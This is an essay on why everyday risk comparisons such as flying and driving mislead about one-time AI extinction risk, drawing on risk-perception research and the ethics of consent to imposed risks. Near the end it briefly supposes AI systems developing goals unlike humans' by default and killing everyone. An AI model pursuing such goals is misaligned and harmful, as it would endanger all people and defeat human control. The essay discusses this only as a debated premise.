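# Why everyday per-trip risk analogies mislead about one-time collective catastrophes

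## The aeroplane analogy and the terms needed to test it

People who argue about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone often compare the danger to a familiar one, such as flying, driving or crossing a street. They use these risk comparisons to convey how large a risk is or whether a sensible person would accept it, and often both.

AI risk is often compared to a flight on an unsafe aeroplane. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay for The New York Times, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The engineers stand for AI researchers. In a 2022 survey of these researchers, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent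 or more. Harari, Harris and Raskin add that technology companies are "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane".

A reader who imagines boarding the aircraft can easily say no, because they lose little by going home. Harari and colleagues recognise that the real passengers are not choosing, since their essay describes humanity as already being put on the aircraft by somebody else. They address their remedy to world leaders rather than to passengers, and they want AI developed at whatever speed allows people to get it right. The thought experiment has no equivalent of this remedy, because its only options are to board or not to board.

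The analogy gives the views of only half the engineers. If the other half thought the chance of a crash was zero, and the passenger gave every engineer equal weight, the combined estimate would be 5 percent. Passengers would still refuse to board at 5 percent, so the omission doesn't weaken the story, but it matters to anyone who takes 10 percent as the whole profession's estimate. The crash also kills everyone on board, whereas the survey question also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive.

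The essay also makes another kind of comparison, which has attracted less attention. Harari and colleagues write that drug companies cannot sell new medicines without rigorous safety checks. This comparison concerns what a manufacturer may do to other people, and it doesn't require an estimate of the odds.

Writers still use the aeroplane analogy and variations on it. In August 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), replaced the plane with a taxi whose driver offers to jump a rising bridge. In January 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, by the University of Queensland researcher Noetel (2026), asked readers to imagine boarding a plane in a world where five Dreamliners crash every day. Noetel contrasted a survey finding that 94 percent of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards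 with expert assessments that current AI development is 4,000 times riskier. Five crashes a day would be a steady toll that anyone could count, whereas AI is not killing people at that rate and the comparison rests on what forecasters expect.

The analogy changed again in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic brought the extinction debate to a mass audience. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Boeing's head of safety tells a passenger before takeoff that there is a one-in-10 chance "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe". Refusing to fly that day would do nothing about the danger, because it comes from a future aeroplane. On 30 November, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (2026), by the newsletter writer BrooklynDad_Defiant!, returned to the 2023 question, but its subtitle cited a Nobel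 laureate's estimate of 10 to 20 percent in place of the essay's engineers.

### The same kind of comparison as reassurance

People also use everyday risks to argue the opposite case. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of AMI Labs, wrote on Twitter that almost everyone thinks superhuman AI can be made safe, and that almost no one expects imperfect safety to "spell doom on humanity". He considered the remaining risk "worth the benefits, like driving, flying, or paying online". A reader quoted the tweet in a comment on jai's Effective Altruism Forum post and asked how LeCun could see things so differently from others in the field.

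The argument is right that nobody lives at zero risk or sensibly tries to. Häggström, who thinks the AI companies are behaving unacceptably, fully accepts this. He would not object if the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because he runs a larger risk whenever he crosses a street. He adds that crossing a street even carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The mere possibility of disaster is therefore not enough reason to object to AI, since the same reasoning would rule out crossing a street.

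LeCun's comparison with driving depends on his claim, one sentence earlier, that imperfect safety does not lead to extinction. If that is true, the remaining harms plausibly do resemble road accidents and stolen card numbers, which hurt some people and leave others able to improve the brakes and the passwords. The comparison does not support the claim itself, so it does not show that people should accept a risk of extinction because they accept the risk of driving. Someone who says "we take risks every time we drive" without LeCun's premise makes a much weaker argument than his.

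LeCun also discusses aircraft at greater length in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He says it would have been stupid in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hope for the best. Airliners became very safe over decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and he thinks that designing a reliable machine takes far more expertise than imagining ways for it to fail. An editor's note describes the history of aviation safety as a process of trial and error. His example is weakest here, because trial and error requires people who survive the errors.

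### What the number refers to, and who believes it

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that advanced AI kills all humans, but many of the figures in public debate cover a wider range of outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that insiders use the shorthand p(doom), which means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American describes a team that counted only the death of every human. The blogger Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, focused on the parenthesis in his title, a phrase he took from Samuel Marks, and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

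Some of the people closest to AI take the risk of extinction seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent. Nvidia's chief executive called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing real harm and that talk of extinction by 2030 makes matters worse. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, in a week when laboratory staff, members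 of Congress and the European Union were calling for limits on AI.

### Terms

Per-exposure risk is the probability of harm from one unit of an activity, such as one flight. In the 2023 thought experiment it is 10 percent, so an airline running a hundred such flights a day would lose about ten aircraft daily. The question horrifies readers partly because they know roughly how often planes crash, and 10 percent is far higher.

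Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 10 percent chance of a crash that kills all 200 people on board has an expected loss of 20 deaths. Benthall breaks this into three factors, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E is what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable it is. If half the people would survive, V is 0.5 and the expected loss falls to 10 deaths. For extinction, V is 1 by definition.

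Häggström does the same calculation for the release of a single AI model. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths, which he calls an awful lot of corpses for one technical product. He doesn't rest his case on this figure, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. The figure is also an average of the only two possible outcomes in his example, no deaths and eight billion deaths, and it resembles neither.

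Individual risk is one person's probability of death from a hazard. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats an AI catastrophe as an individual risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones puts the US mortality risk from Covid-19 at roughly 0.3 percent, and notes that the country in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response.

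Collective risk is the probability distribution over how many people a hazard kills together. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 percent individual risk. If their deaths are independent, about ten die, and the chance that all of them do is negligible. If a single event kills either everyone or no one, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The individual risk, the expected loss of ten deaths and any valuation per person, like Jones's $100,000, are the same in both cases, and only the distribution of deaths differs.

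Baseline risk is the danger that remains if nobody takes the risky action. Suppose humanity's chance of extinction this century is 3 percent without advanced AI and 10 percent with it. AI then adds seven percentage points. If the chance without AI were 15 percent instead, AI would lower the risk by five points. These figures are invented, but people disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. A columnist in the Bangkok Post argues that AI is more likely to lower it, because better science is the way to limit the existential risks humanity already faces, and that the default path without AI is "hardly comforting".

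### Questions to put to any comparison

Six questions help show how much of a familiar risk carries over to an unfamiliar one. They apply to reassuring comparisons as much as to frightening ones.

1. Who chose the risk? A passenger buys a ticket. Häggström remarks that his reckless taxi driver at least asks the people in the back seat, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

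2. What unit does the number cover? The 2023 question is about one flight, Noetel's crashes come by the day, and Hubinger's estimate spans a decade. Ten percent per flight and 10 percent per decade are very different risks for anyone who flies more than once in ten years.

3. How often do people run the risk? Commuters drive thousands of times. Extinction can happen once, though the decisions that might lead to it can recur: Häggström warns that a company which accepts a 2 percent risk for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its rivals.

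4. Where does the number come from? Airlines and regulators can count flights and crashes. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates the odds of an AI catastrophe "is really just making a wild guess", and his own estimate is among the most quoted.

5. Who dies together? A car crash kills a few people and an airliner a few hundred, and in both cases there are relatives to mourn, investigators to find the cause and other travellers to benefit from the repair. The passengers in the 2023 essay die together, which brings it closer to extinction than a comparison with driving, but the world outside the aircraft goes on.

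6. What happens if one declines? The traveller who refuses to board misses a holiday. For AI the answer depends on the baseline risk and on what others do in the meantime. Harari and colleagues raise one form of this worry themselves, that the West might lose to China if it does not go as fast as possible, and answer that the uncontrolled release of AI could be the very reason it loses. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help to avert it. A person who is content to stay at the gate has no need of an argument like Aaronson's, since nothing at the gate is trying to kill him.

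## Voluntary and involuntary risks in risk-perception research

The passenger in the aeroplane analogy can refuse to fly, whereas nobody can refuse a risk of human extinction. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much this kind of difference matters to the public, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If the figure held generally, someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to climb a mountain would accept only about 1 in 10 million from a hazard that other people imposed on them and that brought the same benefit.

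### Starr's ratio

Starr inferred people's preferences from their behavior, a method known as revealed preferences. He assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology, and that these patterns last long enough to support predictions. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write that the method rests on the broader assumption that society has reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. On that view, the public accepts the death rate from any established activity.

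For each activity, Starr estimated a risk of death and a benefit in dollars per person. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of American output per head, by estimating how far output might fall without it. When he plotted risk against benefit, voluntary activities fell along one curve and involuntary ones along a lower curve. On both, risk rose with roughly the third power of benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit carried about eight times the risk. The voluntary curve was about three orders of magnitude higher, which is where the ratio of 1,000 comes from. Data on mining seemed to confirm the third power, since accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the wage.

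Starr presented these results as interesting points, with caveats, but later writers sometimes treated them as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's data to check his results.

Otway and Cohen began with the miners. Workers in safe jobs also earn a wage, so only part of a miner's pay can be compensation for danger. They subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of what a coal miner earned for basic services in 1967, and found that the cubic relationship disappeared and risk rose linearly with the remainder.

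The curves for other activities were no better. A line fitted to the voluntary points gave an exponent of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen dropped it, fitted a line to the other three, and got an exponent of about 6.

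The exponents determine whether the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk changes with benefit. If both are 3, the ratio is the same at every level of benefit. If they are 1.8 and 6, the ratio shrinks with the 4.2th power of benefit, so doubling the benefit divides it by about 18. Where the ratio is 1,000, a benefit roughly five times larger brings it down to 1, and beyond that point the public would appear to accept more involuntary than voluntary risk. This result is not credible either. Otway and Cohen warn that a fit to so few points changes greatly when a single point moves, and they used the fits only to test Starr's exponents of 3.

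Starr's data points could easily move with a different method of valuing benefits. Otway and Cohen valued electricity by the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries and got at most about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, as large as the whole difference Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

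Flying and driving are the standard examples of risks that people choose, but Starr classed both commercial aviation and motor vehicles as involuntary. His ratio therefore doesn't explain why AI differs from flying, since both would count as involuntary.

Otway and Cohen also objected that accident records, however good, show how many people died but not how dangerous people thought an activity was or why they took part. Starr had noted that Americans took up car travel as it became safer, and read the level at which the risk settled as society's judgement of what was acceptable. But while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income after inflation grew about fourfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car. Otway and Cohen rejected Starr's figure for how much more risk people accept voluntarily, but they still thought that personal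 control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept.

### The psychometric method

In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, nuclear power, surgery and vaccinations. Researchers call this approach psychometric because it measures attitudes. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 and kept as close to the original wording as they could.

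One group of participants judged the benefits of each item to society and the other judged the risk of dying from it. Each group ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as much risk or benefit as a 10. The instructions told each group to ignore what the other was judging.

All participants then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The acceptable level is the perceived risk divided by that factor. In 2013, participants who had judged risks gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them, on average, 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

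This part of the study tested Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. In 1978 the participants wanted more safety in half of their judgements and found the present risk acceptable in only 40 percent. By 2013 those shares were 26 and 66 percent. The 1978 participants tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they thought beneficial, as Starr had supposed, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in their two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship.

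In the last task everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far personal skill or diligence can avert death
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
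- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the ratings across participants, producing a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the scales rose and fell together from one hazard to the next. Factor analysis summarises such a pattern with fewer dimensions. It finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. Each standardised scale contributes one unit of variance, so the total is nine. In 1978 one factor accounted for 5.30 units, or 59 percent, and another for 1.91, or 21 percent.

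These factors became known as unknown risk and dread risk. The table below gives the loadings, the correlations between each scale and each factor. A positive loading means hazards near the named end of the scale score high on the factor.

| Scale, by the end scored 7 | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
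| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978 involuntariness was almost unrelated to the dread factor. By 2013 it loaded equally on both factors, and lack of control had become one of the main components of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that this brings their results closer to those of studies by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein after 1978.

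The link between involuntariness and gut-level dread seems to have weakened a little between 1978 and 2013, if it changed at all, so the table is not evidence that Americans came to dread involuntary risks more. Multiplying two scales' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the scales that the factors imply. For these two scales, it is about 0.61 in 1978 and 0.46 in 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber directly measured a correlation of 0.39. The dread factor itself moved, and in 2013 it lay closer to the scales for dread and catastrophe. Each study had only 30 hazards and about 75 people, so Fox-Glassman and Weber rightly treat the comparison as qualitative.

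In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that the higher an activity scores on dread, the riskier lay people think it is, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more strictly they want government to regulate it. The unknown-risk factor tends to have little connection with how risky they think an activity is. Experts' judgements of risk follow annual deaths and are unrelated to either factor.

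### Whether voluntariness matters by itself

Involuntary hazards tend to be ones that people cannot control, do not understand well, and often fear will kill many at once. A general preference for chosen risks might therefore be a dislike of these features. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein came to suspect this in *Facts and Fears* (1980). Although they had not set out to test Starr's claim, their results suggested that people might demand stricter standards because of a hazard's potential for catastrophe, and that involuntariness might only accompany that potential. They also found that acceptable risk was more closely related to perceived benefit than to voluntariness.

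In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (1993), Gregory and Mendelsohn analysed data from the same research group, in which 175 people rated 84 products, technologies and activities. When involuntariness was the only explanatory variable, it predicted dread with a standardised coefficient of 0.39 and perceived risk with one of 0.20. When they added catastrophic potential, threat to future generations, immediacy, newness, fairness, expected deaths and benefits, its coefficients fell to −0.03 for dread and −0.01 for perceived risk. They suggest that voluntariness may stand in for other things, such as whether the people who bear a risk also receive its benefits.

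The result is good but limited evidence against a separate bonus for voluntary risks. If people dread a hazard partly because others impose it, and the imposition also makes it seem unfair, holding fairness constant removes some of the effect of the imposition. Gregory and Mendelsohn also left out the control scale because they wanted features that a risk manager could change, so their analysis cannot separate voluntariness from control.

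Fox-Glassman and Weber reached a different answer with a regression on all nine scales. Each point towards the involuntary end went with a 10.2-point rise in perceived risk, on a measure whose highest average was 77. But in the same regression, hazards also seemed riskier when people could control them and when those exposed knew the danger precisely, and dread had no significant additional effect. Handguns, smoking and police work probably explain some of this, since people think them dangerous and know the risks they are taking. With nine overlapping scales and 30 hazards, a regression's estimates for individual scales can be unreliable, so the 10.2-point figure deserves little weight alone. In 1978 the simple correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08, against 0.64 for dread.

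A low correlation with perceived risk does not quite refute Starr, because his claim was about how much risk people tolerate. Someone can think smoking is extremely dangerous and still believe that adults should be allowed to smoke. In 2013, the participants gave smoking a risk score of 56 but wanted hardly any change in that risk, while they scored motor vehicles at 50 and wanted a large reduction.

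### From the average to the individual

Patterns in average risk ratings may not describe how any individual perceives risk. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested this with 382 online participants and 24 activities, nine of which they had added to reflect contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. They had every participant rate both benefits and risks so that they could study each person's answers separately. The averages again produced dread risk and unknown risk, even with the new hazards, but they found only modest support for the same structure among individuals.

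They also found a very strong inverse relationship between perceived benefit and perceived risk, so people who thought an activity beneficial tended to think it safe. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no relationship between the two across their 30 items, but they had separate groups rate benefit and risk. An inverse relationship within individuals can disappear from averages if people disagree about which activities are beneficial. This matters for AI because one person may see it as a useful tool and another as a threat, and their average rating would describe neither person's view.

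Maps of risk perception also depend on how researchers put the question. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Johnson and Tversky, who asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were, without giving them scales. People judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, though its ratings on the usual characteristics were very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues conclude that there is no universal map. Someone who says that AI is like an aeroplane is also judging similarity directly, and two risks that feel alike may differ on most of the characteristics that predict how people want them regulated.

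### Placing extinction from AI on the map

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used the factors to forecast reactions to technologies the public had barely noticed. In 1985 they observed that recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, shared several characteristics with nuclear power, and predicted that it could meet similar opposition if it ever caught the public's attention.

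Extinction from AI can be rated on the same scales, though such ratings are inferred from the scales' wording, not from a survey. Very few people have any say over whether companies build advanced AI, and nobody could escape extinction by skill or diligence. The danger is new, lies in the future, and would kill everyone at once, and neither scientists nor the public know it precisely. It should therefore rank high on both factors, near where nuclear power was in 1978 or beyond it. Nuclear power has since become more familiar. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, although it was still among the most dreaded.

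AI in general would fall elsewhere on the map. A person who rates "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot, a medical scan or a lost job, all of which are more familiar and less deadly than extinction. A dread score for AI would therefore not measure what people think about extinction.

The scales also stop at 7. On the scale from hazards that kill people one at a time to hazards that kill large numbers at once, commercial aviation averaged 6.00 in 2013, slightly above nuclear power at 5.97. Human extinction would kill eight billion people, yet it could score at most one point higher than an airliner carrying a few hundred, so these ratings cannot show whether people appreciate how much larger the AI risk is.

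### Harsher judgement, justified judgement and probability

Writers who cite this research often treat three separate claims as one: that people judge involuntary risks more harshly, that they are right to do so, and that their ratings measure how probable the harm is.

The studies above only partly support the claim that people judge involuntary risks more harshly. Surveys cannot settle whether people are right to do so, which is an ethical question about consent and fairness. A majority may object to a risk for bad reasons. An objection may also be sound even if the effect of voluntariness disappears in a regression, because the regression shows what correlates with people's answers and does not examine their reasons.

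A high dread score is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Lay people can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk differ from those estimates. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that expected deaths strongly affected ratings of risk but had little or no effect on dread. Both ratings fell when people got personal pleasure from the thing they were rating, so Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that the ratings are closer to a judgement of harm minus benefit than to a measure of the hazard.

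Public fear of a catastrophe is poor evidence that it is unlikely. Even if people fear AI only because it seems new, uncontrollable and catastrophic, as nuclear power does, that explains the fear but does not tell us the probability. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein considered this problem for nuclear power. People judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it, so vivid stories can inflate public fear. But the same habit can mislead experts, who may overlook a way for a system to fail because it does not come to mind. When the researchers removed whole branches from a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, experienced mechanics barely noticed that half the possibilities were missing. The researchers did not claim to know whether the public or the nuclear industry had the better estimate.

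Some dread that looks excessive may also be a sensible response to new information. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed no one immediately, yet it damaged the whole industry. Slovic and colleagues argue that people see an accident in a poorly understood technology as a sign of worse ones to come. The public learns little about trains from a train crash, but may learn from a reactor accident that the engineers' calculations were wrong.

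### Voluntariness as a matter of degree

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that no clear line separates voluntary risks from involuntary ones, and that voluntariness is a matter of degree. When people call a risk involuntary, they may mean that it is difficult or expensive to avoid. A commuter without a bus route can technically refuse to drive, and a family can technically move away from a polluted town, but we hesitate to call those risks voluntary because avoiding them would be so difficult or expensive.

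The 2013 ratings fit the first half of this objection well. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), participants rated mountain climbing 1.61, commercial aviation 2.88, motor vehicles 3.04, surgery 3.99, electric power 4.24 and nuclear power 5.08. Surgery was rated near the middle even though patients agree to operations, presumably because illness leaves them little choice. No item was rated at either end of the scale. Starr had to sort activities like these into two categories, so it is unsurprising that the resulting curves were unstable.

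The difficulty of avoiding a risk explains ratings of voluntariness less well than it first appears to. Participants rated smoking 1.66, almost as voluntary as skiing at 1.57, although cigarettes are far harder to give up. They may have been thinking of the decision to start. Ratings of voluntariness were also closely related to ratings of control (involuntary and controllable correlated at −0.80) and of how well the people exposed knew the danger. People's idea of a voluntary risk seems to include knowing about it and having some influence over it, as well as being able to avoid it.

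Sunstein's point that voluntariness comes in degrees still improves the comparison between AI and flying, because we can ask how hard each risk is to avoid instead of calling one imposed and the other chosen. A person can avoid a dangerous flight by missing a holiday, whereas a person who distrusts AI companies can cancel every subscription, move to a remote island and remain exactly as exposed to extinction as before. Even on a scale of degrees, then, the risk of extinction is at the unavoidable end, far from the risk of flying.

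But avoidability cannot be all that makes a risk voluntary. An engineer at an AI company chose to work on a dangerous model, understands it better than almost anyone, and expects to be paid well for it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot made no such choice and expects little benefit. If the model kills everyone, neither could have escaped, even if the engineer had resigned. Yet the farmer seems to have the stronger complaint.

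## Consent to a risk and the imposition of a risk

The farmer's complaint seems stronger than the engineer's, perhaps because she agreed to something when she took the job at the AI company and he did not. People who object that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives are often objecting to the lack of consent more than to the size of the risk.

### What a passenger agrees to

When people consent, they agree to let someone else do something to them, under a certain description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes medical consent this way, and counts it as valid if the patient is informed, chooses voluntarily and is capable of deciding. The description limits what the consent covers, so a patient who lets a doctor examine a mole has not agreed to surgery. For the same reason, a person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has not agreed to a risk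 of extinction.

To consent to a risk, people need to know roughly how dangerous it is and be able to bear the consequences of refusing it. They also need authority over whatever they put at risk. That authority is rarely in question for competent adult patients, who risk their own bodies, but it matters when one decision endangers many people.

An airline passenger meets all these conditions. She knows that airliners rarely crash, she can choose not to fly, and the life she risks is her own. But she consents only for herself, and the people in a house that the aircraft might hit have not agreed to the risk.

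Residents of a town polluted by a factory are in a worse position, and sometimes nobody can tell them how large their risk is. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 percent. About five more people fall ill, but researchers cannot distinguish an increase this small from chance. The residents might therefore lack the information they need to consent, even if the factory hides nothing. Those who suspect the factory may stay only because moving is too expensive.

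A child passenger cannot consent, so a parent decides. Parents have less authority over a child's life than adults have over their own. An adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, but courts often overrule parents who refuse one for a young child. Similarly, a parent may take a child on an ordinary flight, but hardly on one with a 10 percent chance of crashing, even if she would accept those odds for herself. If every adult on Earth accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction, they would also be risking the lives of more than two billion children.

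People who are not yet born can neither learn of a risk nor refuse it. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, notes that people who do not exist cannot explicitly consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that children inherit.

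The philosopher Ekeli relies on needs instead of consent. Future people will need food and water as we do, so threatening their ability to meet such needs is one of the conditions under which imposing a risk on them is, on the face of it, immoral. This doesn't straightforwardly cover extinction, because there would be no future people with unmet needs. There may be other strong reasons to want future generations to exist, but the argument from consent is stronger when it concerns people who are alive now.

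### The argument from lack of consent

The argument against AI companies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk of death on other people without their consent wrongs them.
2. Companies that develop advanced AI impose such a risk on nearly everyone.
3. Almost none of these people have consented.
4. Therefore these companies wrong nearly everyone.

A case of Russian roulette supports the first premise. The philosopher Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines that A aims a revolver with one loaded chamber at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never finds out. B suffers neither injury nor fear, but A has still wronged him. A bystander could justifiably have used force to stop A, the state could punish A, and A's enjoyment, however great, would not excuse him.

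If this is right, AI companies could wrong people even if their systems never harm anyone. Häggström describes a precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the report on the question recommended further work. The people who decided to go ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

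People in the AI industry dispute the second premise most often. LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive deny that there is a serious risk of extinction, and if they are right the argument fails. Häggström replies that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. A company might also say that its rivals would build the same system anyway. This affects how much good the company would do by stopping, but it is a weak defence of its own conduct, just as A is not entitled to play Russian roulette on B merely because somebody else is about to.

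A company could also argue that AI would reduce people's overall risk of death, because it might cure diseases or avert other disasters. The company would then resemble a surgeon more than a gunman, but surgeons need consent too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial medical intervention on a competent adult is generally impermissible without her consent, even when it would help her and her doctors recommend it. One difference from surgery does favour the company. A patient who refuses an operation normally decides only for herself, while anyone with a veto over AI would also be deciding for the people it might have cured.

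### The paralysis objection

The first premise refers to a "serious" risk, but it is hard to say which risks are serious. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates the victim's rights. If no probability is small enough, almost every action is wrong. Smith gives the example of a man making toast. There is perhaps a one-in-billions chance that the toaster will start a fire and kill his neighbour, but the neighbour has no right to stop him from using it.

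According to Hansson, if everyone had a right to forbid others from exposing them to risk, the result would be "a society of stalemates". You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might harm me. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

Smith shows why it is hard to defend the obvious solution, a threshold that gives people a right only against risks above a certain size. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and A picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. If he fires it at B, B's risk of being shot is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but A still has no business firing guns at people for fun.

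A threshold can also favour spreading a risk over many people. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond would expose one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Using the river would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is harmed. If the threshold lies between these two individual risks, only the neighbour has a complaint, and the man ought to choose the river.

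McCarthy's own solution is that every imposed risk infringes a right, however small the risk, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this gives rights very little weight, since a wish for toast would be enough to override one. Following a suggestion of Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy answers that making toast differs from firing a revolver in its intention. The gunman intends to impose a risk, whereas the man with the toaster only foresees one. Smith replies that A might fire the revolver only because somebody has promised him a slice of toast. A would then not want to endanger B, but his conduct would be hardly any better.

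Smith thinks the solution lies in the nature of risk, which we can understand through either probability or what is normal. If a toaster kills the neighbour, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, whereas a revolver with one loaded chamber is working normally if it fires. This raises the question of whether an AI catastrophe would require a freak failure or could follow from companies' usual training methods. Critics such as Häggström, who think AI systems will by default develop goals unlike ours, would say it could follow from the usual methods.

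Some writers replace the threshold with compensation, so that people may impose risks if they pay for the harm that results. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, the philosopher Holm finds serious practical problems with both approaches. Holm concludes that the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless there is an adequate account of the threshold. Endörfer is more hopeful, and expects compensation to be an important part of any compromise over risky but highly beneficial activities. Compensation may well help to justify roads and factories, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

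The paralysis objection doesn't refute the first premise at the levels of risk that many AI researchers fear. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 percent chance of killing the victim, which is within Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent for AI. A theory that allows making toast but forbids Russian roulette can also forbid imposing the AI risk, wherever it sets the threshold. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the objection would be much stronger. People who say that we impose risks on each other whenever we drive are right, but they need a separate argument that the risk from AI is small.

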